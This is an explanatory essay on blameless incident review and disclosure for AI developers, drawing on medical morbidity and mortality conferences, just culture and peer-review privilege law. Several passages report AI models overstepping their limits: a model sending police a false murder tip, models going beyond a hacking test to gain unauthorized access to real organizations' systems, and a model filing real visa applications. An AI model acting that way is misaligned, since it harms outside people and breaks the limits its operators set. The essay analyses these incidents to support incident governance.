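# Blameless review and disclosure after AI incidents: lessons from medicine

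## What blameless review means and whom an incident report serves

A blameless review is an inquiry into how a failure became possible, in which people are not punished for what they honestly disclose. Doctors have discussed their failures in closed meetings for about a century, and software engineers write "postmortems" that set out the timeline, causes and fixes of an outage. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same choices about how to investigate, whom to tell and what to keep confidential when one of their systems does harm or nearly does. The review results in a written incident report, and its several groups of readers want different things from it.

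On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the US developer Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police form, it wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News, in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

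Engineers want to know which precaution was missing. Anthropic's instructions, quoted by ABC News, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but contained no rule against sending forms. The police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable", want to know why they weren't told sooner. If detectives had followed the tip to an innocent person, that person would want to know where it came from. A regulator needs to know whether other agencies received similar submissions. Rival developers, whose models browse the same web, need enough detail to check their own instructions for the same gap. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to know what the company knew and when. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds insurers, standards bodies and outside evaluators to the list.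 It also points out that the candor that makes a report useful for prevention makes it useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still found two groups of definitions, one that requires actual harm and one that also includes potential harm.

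The AI Incident Database, a public archive built from press articles and other documents, belongs to the broader group. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". A system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. This does not mean that the developer broke the law or that the system alone was responsible. For near harm, the system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have interrupted it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets that test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was part of the system.

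The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an AI "hazard", a category that includes near misses. The European Union's AI Act is narrower still. It defines a "serious incident" as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition excludes near misses. The wording matters because legal duties to report depend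 on it.

In October 2026, three US agencies started instead from the operator's control over the system. The voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has explicitly or implicitly imposed. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own toward a goal. Such an event counts whether it happens in development, evaluation or use, even if it affects no one outside. A control near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies do not treat an action as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into it.

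The Philadelphia tip would be classified differently under each of these. It is not a serious incident under the EU definition, because none of the listed harms occurred, and in the OECD's terms it is most naturally a hazard. The AI Incident Database could record it as a near harm if the police spam filter, which was not part of the AI system, kept detectives from following a false lead. Under the US guidance, the classification depends on whether the action was "significant" and whether sending the form broke an implicit limit, since no explicit rule forbade it.

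A broad definition of "AI incident" is more useful for learning from failures. Under this definition, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside the limits set for it, in a way that affects people or systems. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Both definitions apply whether or not the system had been publicly released. This matters because several major incidents in 2026 began in testing or internal use and still affected outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).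 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Hoefer describes another test in which a model could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one and filed 20 incomplete US visa applications. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in deployment, which would exclude incidents like these.

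### The systems view of error and just culture

The idea that a review should look beyond the person who made the mistake owes much to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. Under the person approach, managers look for carelessness, forgetfulness or negligence in the nurse or pilot at the "sharp end", and respond with discipline, retraining and more written procedures. Under the system approach, they expect errors even in the best organizations and ask why the defenses failed to catch them.

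Reason pictured those defenses (alarms, barriers, procedures and trained people) as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. Harm usually comes only when holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or machine. Others come from latent conditions created by designers, managers and people who write procedures, sometimes years earlier. An organization can find and repair a latent condition before anyone is hurt, but the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

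In the Philadelphia case, the active failure was the model's act. The latent conditions included instructions with no rule about forms, practice tasks on live websites and a process that took ten weeks to discover what had happened. The last layer of defence, a spam filter that Anthropic neither built nor controlled, worked. Reason wrote about human operators, who can fear punishment and hide their mistakes. His argument applies to the people who wrote the instructions, chose the websites and decided how closely to watch, but in that respect it does not apply to a model.

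Reason opposed blame on practical grounds. Organizations need detailed accounts of mishaps and near misses to find the conditions that repeatedly lead to error, and people give those accounts only where they trust how they will be treated afterwards. He cited a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. He also argued that the person approach, which blames individuals, serves managers' interests by separating an individual's unsafe act from any responsibility of the institution. The systems view moves much of the responsibility from staff to the organization that set their working conditions, so it does not excuse everyone.

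American medicine officially adopted this view with *To Err is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. Two large studies had found adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than by the illness, in 2.9% and 3.7% of hospitalizations. More than half of these events were preventable. Extrapolated nationally, the findings implied 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year from medical error. The committee behind the report argued that blaming an individual does little to stop the next person from making the same error, but insisted that people remain responsible for their actions. It called for cutting errors by at least half within five years. A later assessment, *Five Years After to Err is Human*, found little evidence of systematic, widespread improvement, and noted that public support for patient safety often depended on assigning blame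 instead of redesigning systems.

Responsibility without blame needs a rule for the cases where blame is fair, and just culture supplies one. It excuses honest error but holds people answerable for reckless or deliberate acts. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea from aviation into health care, set out three classes of behavior in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007):

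- **Human error** is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The organization should fix the system and, in the words of the patient-safety organization ECRI, in *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, "console the individual".
- **At-risk behavior** is a shortcut that the person believes is justified, such as skipping a second check of a patient's identity. Marx recommends coaching and better system design. Nurse managers, Marx reported, regard this class as the largest source of harm.
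- **Reckless behavior** is a choice to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx considers punishment appropriate here.

Marx asks managers to judge the choice, not the outcome. A surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check deserves the same response whether or not the patient is harmed. Hospitals have often judged by outcome instead, which is known as severity bias. AI developers can show the same bias. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That phrase describes outcomes, and the outcome in Philadelphia depended partly on a spam filter. The decision to let a model practice on live pages would have been the same if the tip had reached a detective.

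Just culture's weak point is distinguishing a shortcut from recklessness. Marx largely leaves each organization to draw that line, and concedes that a hospital can drift until outsiders see practices its staff consider normal as reckless. Marx's example is hand-washing between patients, where compliance was near 50% and nobody lost privileges over it. Internet access in AISI's cyber tests raises a related problem. Switching it on was standard at the time, though the institute has since stopped doing so. A review of only the testers' choices would have found that they followed normal practice.

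### Four kinds of protection

People who want more candid reports often ask for "protection", which can mean four separate things. Suppose the false tip had reached detectives, they had questioned an innocent neighbor, and the neighbor had sued the developer. Suppose also that an engineer had written in an internal report, "The model could send live forms, and I knew it in June."

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
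|---|---|---|
| Anonymity: the report carries no name | The engineer's manager cannot read off whom to discipline | Colleagues may guess the author from the details, investigators may be unable to ask a follow-up question, and the neighbor's lawyer can still use the text |
| Confidentiality: a rule or promise limits who may see the report | Recipients may not pass it to the press, to rivals or to the neighbor | A court may order the company to produce it, and a manager who is allowed to read it may still act on it |
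| Privilege: a legal rule keeps the report out of court and away from the opposing party | The neighbor's lawyer cannot obtain the report or use it at trial | The lawyer can usually still seek the underlying facts, such as server logs and the model's original instructions |
| Safe harbor: whoever reports an incident faces a reduced penalty or none | The authority that made the promise cannot impose the full penalty | The report may become public, and the neighbor may still sue unless the safe harbor covers lawsuits |

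A company can promise its staff confidentiality, but only the law can create privilege. An engineer who confuses the two may write more frankly than is safe. A safe harbor protects the developer from a fine without hiding anything, so the neighbor could still learn exactly what happened.

Confidentiality can also protect people other than the reporter. Anthropic left out the names of the organizations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and acknowledged that it gave less detail as a result. This helped those organizations but made it harder for engineers elsewhere to check for the same flaw.

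### The learning position and the accountability position

The debate over protection in medicine, and now in AI, has two positions. The learning position is that people speak only when they are protected. A nurse or engineer who expects a frank account to end in dismissal or a lawsuit will write a vague one or none, and the organization will repeat the failure. The Institute of Medicine reported that health care providers saw the liability system as a serious obstacle to uncovering errors and learning from them. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists worries about confidentiality, liability and public disclosure among the obvious barriers to reporting. If the learning position is right, stronger protection should bring more reports, and those reports should lead to safer care or safer systems.

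Advocates of accountability argue that protection removes the pressure to fix what went wrong and denies victims their right to know. An organization that can keep a failure secret can also leave it unrepaired with few consequences. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* uses this argument as part of its case for mandatory reporting. The prospect of penalties and public exposure gives hospitals a reason to improve, and requiring all hospitals to report keeps careless ones from avoiding costs that careful ones bear. If this view is right, the same failures should recur under secrecy, and openness should lead to repairs without greatly reducing the number of reports.

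The two positions conflict less than they seem to if different reports can serve different purposes. The Institute itself proposed two separate tracks, with mandatory reports for deaths and serious harm and voluntary, confidential reports for a broader set of errors. It warned that either track is useless if nobody acts on the reports, so a rise in their number does not by itself show that the learning position is right.

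AI also changes how much depends on people speaking up. A hospital error usually has a witness, whereas Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorized access by searching stored transcripts, eventually about 481 million of them. Such logs can reveal a failure that no employee has mentioned, which weakens the argument that only protected staff can bring it to light. The argument still has some force, because Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Logs may also fail to show what staff knew. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, lawmakers asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether network logs existed and who was responsible for reviewing them. The first question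 is the most likely to need a frank answer from an employee, and its answer is the one a plaintiff would most want.

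## The morbidity and mortality conference

A morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference is a regular meeting where clinicians discuss complications and deaths among their patients. It is one of medicine's oldest ways of reviewing failure. Hospitals hold these conferences in private, but Ernest Codman, the Boston surgeon usually credited with starting the practice, wanted hospitals to publish their results.

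### From Codman's cards to a closed meeting

Codman was an assistant surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 1900s. His "end result idea" was that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and should ask why if it had not. *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918) described a card for each patient that recorded the symptoms, the diagnosis that led to the treatment, the main points of the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards.

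Once a week, the chief of a surgical service would read the latest cards and mark every imperfect result with a code. Four codes stood for errors: of skill, of judgment, of diagnosis, and of care or equipment. The other codes covered the patient's disease, a refusal of treatment, and "calamities of surgery" that nobody yet knew how to prevent. Codman estimated that a chief could review a 60-bed service in an hour. An "efficiency committee" of trustees, administrators and doctors would then look for improvements. The system assigned responsibility for each failure, sometimes to the surgeon and sometimes to the hospital's organization.

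Codman did not expect hospitals to do this unprompted. Few surgeons outperformed their colleagues by enough to welcome a comparison, the work was tedious, and neither trustees nor the public would pay for it. Trustees audited the hospital's accounts but not the results of its treatments. Codman therefore relied on publicity. He published every case from his small private hospital with the errors marked, and argued that this discouraged him from deceiving anyone, while the privacy of the large endowed hospitals "encourages deception". A reviewer, in *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), knew of no other hospital that had published such a series.

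Codman did not recommend that other hospitals publish criticisms as harsh as those he had made of himself. He warned that a chief who judged junior colleagues so strictly would soon lose their goodwill. The public would see the results, but much of the criticism of individuals could stay inside the hospital.

Boston's doctors reacted badly, partly because Codman provoked them. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) recounts that Codman resigned from Massachusetts General in 1914 to protest promotion by seniority, then applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results were better than other surgeons'. The next year, while chairing a medical society meeting, he showed a cartoon of wealthy Bostonians as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs toward Harvard's doctors while the hospital's trustees wondered whether to tell the truth. He lost his Harvard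 teaching post, his position as chair of the society and part of his income. Doctors also disliked the idea of involving people from outside medicine, according to *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*.

Later conferences still reviewed cases but no longer had an outside audience. Alpha Omega Alpha's *Improving surgery* (2021) traces their history from Codman through an Anesthesia Mortality Committee in Philadelphia in 1935. US residency programs, which train new doctors in a specialty, have had to include M&M conferences since 1983, according to a review for emergency medicine educators by Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues. The accreditation rules do not specify how to run one. The law generally keeps the discussions out of malpractice suits.

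### One conference, step by step

The Mayo Clinic's family medicine department began a quarterly conference in 2019 for staff at 62 sites. *Using Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to Drive Quality Improvement and Reduce Errors* (Lai, Horn and colleagues, 2023) describes a case the conference reviewed, in which a woman's screening colonoscopy found a mass in her rectum and the doctor took a biopsy. Around the same time, her primary care physician left the practice, and a change in the electronic records system separated colonoscopy reports from pathology reports. Several people handled her results, and she was mistakenly told to repeat the test in three years because of "polyps". Eighteen months later she had invasive rectal cancer.

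A case like this reaches the conference when a clinician submits it to an eight-person review board, which includes staff physicians, residents and advanced practice providers. Members first read the case separately, asking whether it suggests a feasible change to the system, and then vote on whether to take it further. If they accept it, the board reconstructs events in order and looks for physical causes (faulty equipment, missing guidelines), human causes (short staffing, gaps in training) and organizational causes (poor workflow or communication).

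The conference lasts an hour. A moderator opens with the ground rules, including no finger-pointing. A clinician close to the case then has 25 minutes to describe what happened in neutral language. The next 25 minutes are for analysis. Invited specialists answer questions, and staff at other sites comment by video link, anonymously if they wish. The moderator closes with a summary and the next steps.

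In the colonoscopy case, participants proposed that endoscopy staff confer after every procedure, write their reports on a standard form and contact the primary care clinician directly about urgent results. The review board takes such proposals to the department's primary care leaders, who decide what is feasible and are responsible for carrying it out. Lai and colleagues do not say whether the clinics adopted the colonoscopy proposals. In another case, a hospital gave transfusions and intensive care to a dying woman who had told her clinic she wanted comfort care only. After that case, the electronic records system gained an icon for advance directives and prompts to discuss them with patients aged 65 and over.

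A surgical department at the University of Michigan uses a tighter format. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) sets out an eight-slide template for a ten-minute presentation and five minutes of discussion. The right-hand column below illustrates the template with the Mayo case.

| Slide | What it covers | The colonoscopy case in this form |
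|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | The case and presenter | Delayed diagnosis of rectal cancer |
| 2. Case information | One sentence on the event, and whether it is a safety event or a teaching opportunity | Clinic missed urgent follow-up of a rectal mass; safety event |
| 3. Case review | A short history or map of events | Biopsy, change of physician, wrong advice, cancer found 18 months later |
| 4. Potential contributing factors | Possible cultural or cognitive biases and behavior issues | Did the word "polyps" lead staff to expect a harmless result? |
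| 5. Apparent cause analysis | Why care departed from the accepted standard | Separate reports, and several people handling the results |
| 6. Literature review | Research on the standard of care and on prevention | Studies of how clinics track biopsy results |
| 7. Summary and action items | The event, its causes and suggested actions | Standard report form; direct contact about urgent results |
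| 8. Moderator-led discussion | Comments from the audience | Who will check that the contact takes place? |

The Michigan department uses a separate database to track the changes it recommends. The department's guiding principles attribute failure to the process and never to the individual. This goes further than "just culture", which still holds people answerable for recklessness.

### What surgeons forgave

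Surgeons judged one another long before anyone wrote such principles down. The classic account is the sociologist Charles Bosk's *Forgive and Remember* (1979). According to the Association for Academic Surgery's *quasi normative error*, Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s inside the surgical residency at the University of Chicago and sorted errors into four categories. Technical errors are failures of skill, judgmental errors are wrong decisions, normative errors are breaches of duty, and quasi-normative errors are departures from one senior surgeon's preferred way of doing things.

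According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*'s summary of the findings, senior surgeons forgave errors of technique and judgment as long as the person did not repeat them. They saw such errors as part of the job, and even as a chance to teach. But they fiercely reprimanded people for normative errors, such as bad timekeeping, because they saw these as signs of a character flaw that also reflected on the person's superiors.

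Like just culture, this excuses honest error, but the two can lead to different judgments. The group would stop forgiving a surgeon who repeats a technical error because the hospital keeps supplying a badly designed instrument, although in Reason's systems view the cause would be the equipment. The group would also judge harshly a junior doctor who is always late because of an impossible schedule.

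Bosk's surgeons held one another answerable, but only within the profession. They could choose how to treat their patients as long as they were ready to account to other surgeons for every decision. For deaths, they did this mainly at the M&M conference, as VQR's *Morbidity and Mortality* describes. *Medicine and Society* (2011) traces these practices to Jewish and Christian traditions of confession and atonement. If so, surgeons confessed to colleagues, who forgave them, and the patient or family heard neither the confession nor the forgiveness.

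### How often doctors discussed errors

Morbidity and mortality conferences are held in private, which is supposed to make people candid. Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues tested this by sending trained physician observers to conferences at four US academic hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001 (*Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences*, 2003). The observers rated 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery. For each, they recorded whether there had been an adverse event, whether an error had caused it, and whether anyone discussed the error as an error.

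| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a case presentation and discussion | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time given to invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Share of time given to audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases that included an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that participants discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
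| Errors that participants attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) estimates that someone who regularly attended the medicine conference would hear seven discussions of error a year, compared with 44 in surgery. The internists were also more willing to discuss other people's mistakes. Four of the ten medicine cases in which participants discussed errors involved errors by other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. Conference leaders in both departments seldom said plainly that an error was under discussion or acknowledged having made one themselves, so residents rarely saw a senior doctor discuss errors as openly as residents were expected to.

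Surgeons and internists in the same hospitals had the same kind of legal protection, so that protection cannot explain the gap between them. The researchers suspected the cause was an accreditation rule that required surgery conferences to discuss all deaths and complications every week. Internal medicine had no similar rule. If they were right, requiring doctors to present cases did more for candor than promising to keep the discussion private. The comparison can't show how surgeons would have behaved without legal protection, because all the meetings had it. The comparison is also old, and Robert Wachter, then chair of UCSF's patient safety committee, said in 2003 that many of the changes the researchers wanted had already happened.

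### Whether the meetings make patients safer

People who attend M&M conferences generally like them. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a French survey of 698 participants, found that 91% were satisfied with how their conference was run. At Mayo, 85% of survey respondents said the conference had improved their ability to prevent or handle similar cases. Both surveys measured participants' opinions, which can be favorable even if care has not become safer.

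The Michigan study tested whether the template improved the presentations. Attendees rated three monthly conferences before its introduction and three after. Ratings for how well presenters explained contributing factors rose from 3.56 to 3.90 out of 5, and for overall quality from 4.50 to 4.72. One of the largest increases, from 2.88 to 3.78, was in how much attendees expected patient outcomes to improve. The rating for corrective actions improved least in standardized terms. The study had no comparison department, and responses fell from 127 to 61, so the second group may have contained a larger share of enthusiasts.

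The same study describes one repair that is more informative than the ratings. A surgical patient was not receiving the treatment to prevent blood clots that a doctor had ordered, because the electronic record dropped such orders when a patient moved from the surgical recovery phase to a ward. Residents had known about the fault for years and had worked around it, but their knowledge did little good until it reached someone who could change the software. Within two weeks of the conference and its follow-up, a fix to the records system carried the orders over automatically for all patients.

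The best count of such repairs comes from *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016), which followed 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. Of these, 42 produced a total of 282 improvement initiatives, such as new checklists or training. Staff at least partly carried out 76% of the initiatives within a year. The researchers checked documents as well as asking the conference leaders, which makes this figure more reliable than one based on impressions alone. But staff evaluated the effect of only 26% of the initiatives, and only 12% with a formal audit or indicator.

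Conferences that used a standard presentation with visual aids and recorded their decisions scored higher on an index of how many initiatives they produced and how fully they carried them out. The study's method partly explains the link with record-keeping. The researchers found initiatives by reading documents as well as by observing a meeting, so a conference that wrote down its decisions would appear to have produced more initiatives.

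Very little of the research measures effects on patients. François and colleagues cite a few single-hospital studies that found fewer cases of ventilator-associated pneumonia or fewer cardiac arrests, and others that found no improvement. Serious adverse events are rare enough in a single department that even a real benefit could be hard to detect. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* points out that the effect of a meeting is also hard to separate from everything else a hospital does, and finds no definitive evidence that the conferences achieve their aims in education or improvement.

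Systematic reviews have not filled this gap. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found 16 eligible studies, 13 of which used surveys, and judged the evidence insufficient to guide best practice. It excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so it does not show whether the meetings prevent harm. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed conferences that bring surgeons, anesthetists and nurses together, and found only possible benefits over single-discipline meetings. A well-run conference can produce repairs, but nobody has reliably shown that it reduces the number of patients harmed.

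### Criticisms and reforms

The oldest complaint about these conferences is that they shame people. Chathampally and colleagues describe traditional conferences as often punitive and "trial-like", and propose a new name, the case-based error reduction conference. They recommend presenting cases anonymously, training moderators in nonjudgmental language and sending concerns about an individual's competence to a separate peer-review committee. They grade the evidence for moving away from "shame and blame" as expert opinion, the weakest type. They grade their advice on anonymity higher, but in one study that Steel and colleagues reviewed, participants supported anonymity even though it changed neither the perceived educational value of the meetings nor their focus on individuals or systems.

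Some surgeons think this reform has gone too far. *Improving surgery* observes that surgeons now appear in these discussions as crew members instead of captains, and asks whether the "pendulum" has swung too far from individual accountability. Separate peer review addresses part of that concern, provided the cases referred from the conference actually reach the committee.

Hindsight bias is harder to remove, because everyone in the room knows that something went wrong. Chathampally and colleagues recommend telling the audience only what the clinicians knew at each point, asking it to vote on the next step, and then revealing the outcome. Doctors who have just made the same wrong choice are less likely to call it careless. Early interviews with the staff involved also help, since memories shift and the medical record may leave things out.

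Choosing cases by their outcome adds to the problem. François and colleagues recorded 766 case presentations, of which nine were near misses and the rest were deaths or complications. Reviewing more near misses would add failures that happened to end well and weaken the severity bias Marx described.

Seniority can affect which of these failures are reviewed. Steel and colleagues note that in some departments the most senior surgical resident selects the cases, and a junior doctor may hesitate to put forward a consultant's mistake. Fixed triggers reduce that discretion. Emergency departments can automatically pull the records of patients who die there or who return within 72 hours and need admission. Michigan's surgeons and residents must submit every surgical complication, every death within 90 days of surgery and every unplanned return to the operating room within 30 days, although department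 leaders still choose among the submissions. At Mayo, a mixed board votes on the cases, so more people share the choice. However, the board also considers whether a problem is feasible to fix, so it may pass over those that are expensive to fix.

Medical writers often complain that nothing happens after the meeting. In a survey of 33 residency programs that Chathampally and colleagues cite, almost half of the residents reported no feedback on the cases discussed. The problem seems narrower in the French conferences, where staff carried out most initiatives, but only 53% of the initiatives had a named person in charge and 34% had a deadline. Only 14% of the conferences reviewed earlier decisions at each meeting. The simplest remedy is to review them every time, and some conferences set aside five to ten minutes for "quality updates", according to the Society for Academic Specialists in General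 Obstetrics and Gynecology (2022).

The reforms do least about the absence of patients. Even nurses rarely attended the French conferences. In the median department, only 8% of nurses went to at least one meeting in a year. Team-based conferences include a wider range of staff, and Chathampally and colleagues list patient complaints among the sources of cases, but neither reform lets patients attend or gives them a copy of the findings. The record might not show exactly what the clinic told the woman in the colonoscopy case about the "polyps", but she could have told the board. But inviting patients could make staff more guarded, so hospitals that keep the meeting closed need another way to tell patients what they learned.

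An AI developer holding such a meeting would first have to decide who attends. The group would have to include the engineers who wrote the model's instructions and ran the test, the people responsible for monitoring it, and someone from outside the team. The company would also need to settle whether affected outsiders may contribute. It would have to fix in advance which cases qualify, so that a team leader could not leave out an embarrassing one. A sensible rule would cover every action outside the system's limits that reached a real person or organization, and a sample of near misses. Each fix would need an owner, a deadline, and a checker who did not build it and who could delay a release if the fix failed. The checker could rerun the original task many times on the repaired system, which a hospital cannot do with a patient.

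## Legal secrecy for hospital reviews

Hospitals keep M&M conferences closed by custom, but custom alone would not stop a judge from ordering a hospital to hand over the minutes. In most of the United States, a legal rule called the peer-review privilege prevents this. In peer review, a hospital's doctors assess their colleagues' work, and the privilege keeps the records from patients who sue. Its supporters argue that doctors would otherwise stop speaking frankly, but they had almost no evidence for this when the privilege began, and there is still little.

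### The Bredice case and the state statutes

Frank Bredice, a patient at Doctors Hospital in Washington, died on 11 December 1966. In the malpractice suit that followed, the plaintiff asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had discussed the death. The US District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970).

Judge Corcoran reasoned that the committees met only to improve care and that their members expected confidentiality. He wrote that opening the discussions to plaintiffs without "exceptional necessity" would "result in terminating such deliberations", because no doctor would offer constructive criticism that might later be used to denounce a colleague in court. He also thought that what colleagues said afterwards was irrelevant to the case. The privilege was qualified, so a plaintiff could overcome it by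 showing extraordinary circumstances.

There was little evidence for the prediction that the meetings would end. Corcoran heard testimony from one doctor and cited no figures. According to the opinion, the body that accredits hospitals required their staff to review clinical work at least monthly, so a hospital that stopped would have put its accreditation at risk. Disclosure was therefore unlikely to end the meetings, though it might have made them less frank.

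Legislatures nevertheless wrote similar rules into law. The District of Columbia passed its statute partly to codify *Bredice*, according to a later case, *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center*. By 2016 every state except New Jersey had some form of the privilege (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016, *Hospital Quality Improvement*). All but ten states also required confidentiality outside court, though only a few punished a breach. Most states also gave reviewers immunity, which limits lawsuits against them, for example by a doctor they have barred from practicing at the hospital.

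Federal law has no equivalent privilege for peer review, according to Butler Snow's *A Fifty-State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege*. In 2007, a federal appeals court refused to apply a state privilege in a civil rights suit by Russell Adkins, a Black urologist who alleged racial discrimination by a hospital. Two other federal appeals courts had already taken the same position, the law firm Foley & Lardner reported. Doctors who speak at a review therefore cannot be sure the discussion will stay secret, because that depends partly on who sues later and under which law.

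### What the privilege covers

The privilege generally covers the review of an event but leaves the event itself open to investigation. The District of Columbia's statute, quoted in *Spinks*, protects a committee's minutes, analyses, findings and reports, but not the patient's primary health records or the statements people gave to the committee.

If the woman in the Mayo Clinic's colonoscopy case had sued under a rule like this one, her lawyer could have obtained the biopsy result and any record of the advice to come back in three years, and could have questioned the staff who handled her results. But the review board's analysis of why the clinic missed the cancer would have been off limits, so the patient would have had to pay an expert to work that out again from the records.

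States differ in how much of a hospital review they keep secret. Scheutzow (1999) noted in *State Medical Peer Review* that in the 1990s, Vermont barred anyone who had attended a review from testifying about matters raised there, while Maryland's statute covered only the proceedings, records and files.

Staff often encounter the privilege as a notice on a slide. In *Beyond Blame*, Lucey, Corboy and colleagues (2026) teach other hospitals how Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago runs its conferences. Their first slide carries a warning under the Illinois Medical Studies Act that the material is "privileged, strictly confidential" and that unauthorized disclosure is a class A misdemeanor. They advise organizers to consult their lawyers and suggest including a statement that a committee ordered the work to improve care or reduce deaths. The statement covers who asked for a document and why,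 which largely determine whether these laws protect it. A notice does not settle whether material is protected, and this one appears on a slide deck about teaching methods, with practice cases, that the presenters showed at a conference for outsiders.

The Illinois notice also lists the permitted uses of the material, including "granting, limiting, or revoking privileges", meaning a doctor's permission to practice at the hospital. The hospital may therefore revoke that permission because of something the doctor admits in the review, even though a patient's lawyer may not use the admission. Since legal privilege alone does not make a review blameless, hospitals have to add that promise themselves. The Lurie team does so by setting ground rules against blame and removing the names of the care team.

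### Scheutzow's comparison of the states

If secrecy frees doctors to judge one another honestly, states with a stronger privilege should see more peer review. Susan Scheutzow tested this with reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register. Hospitals must notify the register when a review of a doctor's competence or conduct leads them to restrict the doctor's practice there for more than 30 days. Scheutzow graded each state's laws on immunity, privilege, confidentiality and the penalty for failing to report, then compared the grades with 3,328 disciplinary actions that hospitals reported over five years.

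According to the summary by Benson and colleagues, a stronger privilege made no detectable difference to the number of reports, and only a strong penalty for failing to report affected it. This fits what Pierluissi and colleagues found among surgeons and internists, where an obligation also seems to have mattered more than secrecy.

Scheutzow's study is weaker evidence than that summary suggests. Only California, New Jersey and West Virginia were in the group with the strongest penalties, and Scheutzow classed New Jersey and West Virginia, along with one other state, as having no privilege. With so few states, it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of having no privilege, or from anything else unusual about those states. A penalty could also make hospitals report actions they were already taking, without increasing peer review.

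The larger problem is that the study counted reported disciplinary actions, about 82% of which were permanent or of indefinite length, so they came from the most serious cases. Scheutzow assumed that more peer review would lead to more such actions, but acknowledged that the best program might catch a doctor's problems early and never need to discipline anyone. A nurse who feels safe describing a near miss would not appear in these figures. The study gives a reason to doubt that privilege makes hospitals stricter with bad doctors, but it did not test whether privilege helps hospitals learn.

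Benson and colleagues want to abolish all the statutory protections. They argue that secrecy lets reviewers be too lenient with friends and too harsh with rivals, because reviewers are nearly always colleagues from the same hospital. In a survey they cite, outside reviewers handled less than 1% of reviews at 87% of hospitals.

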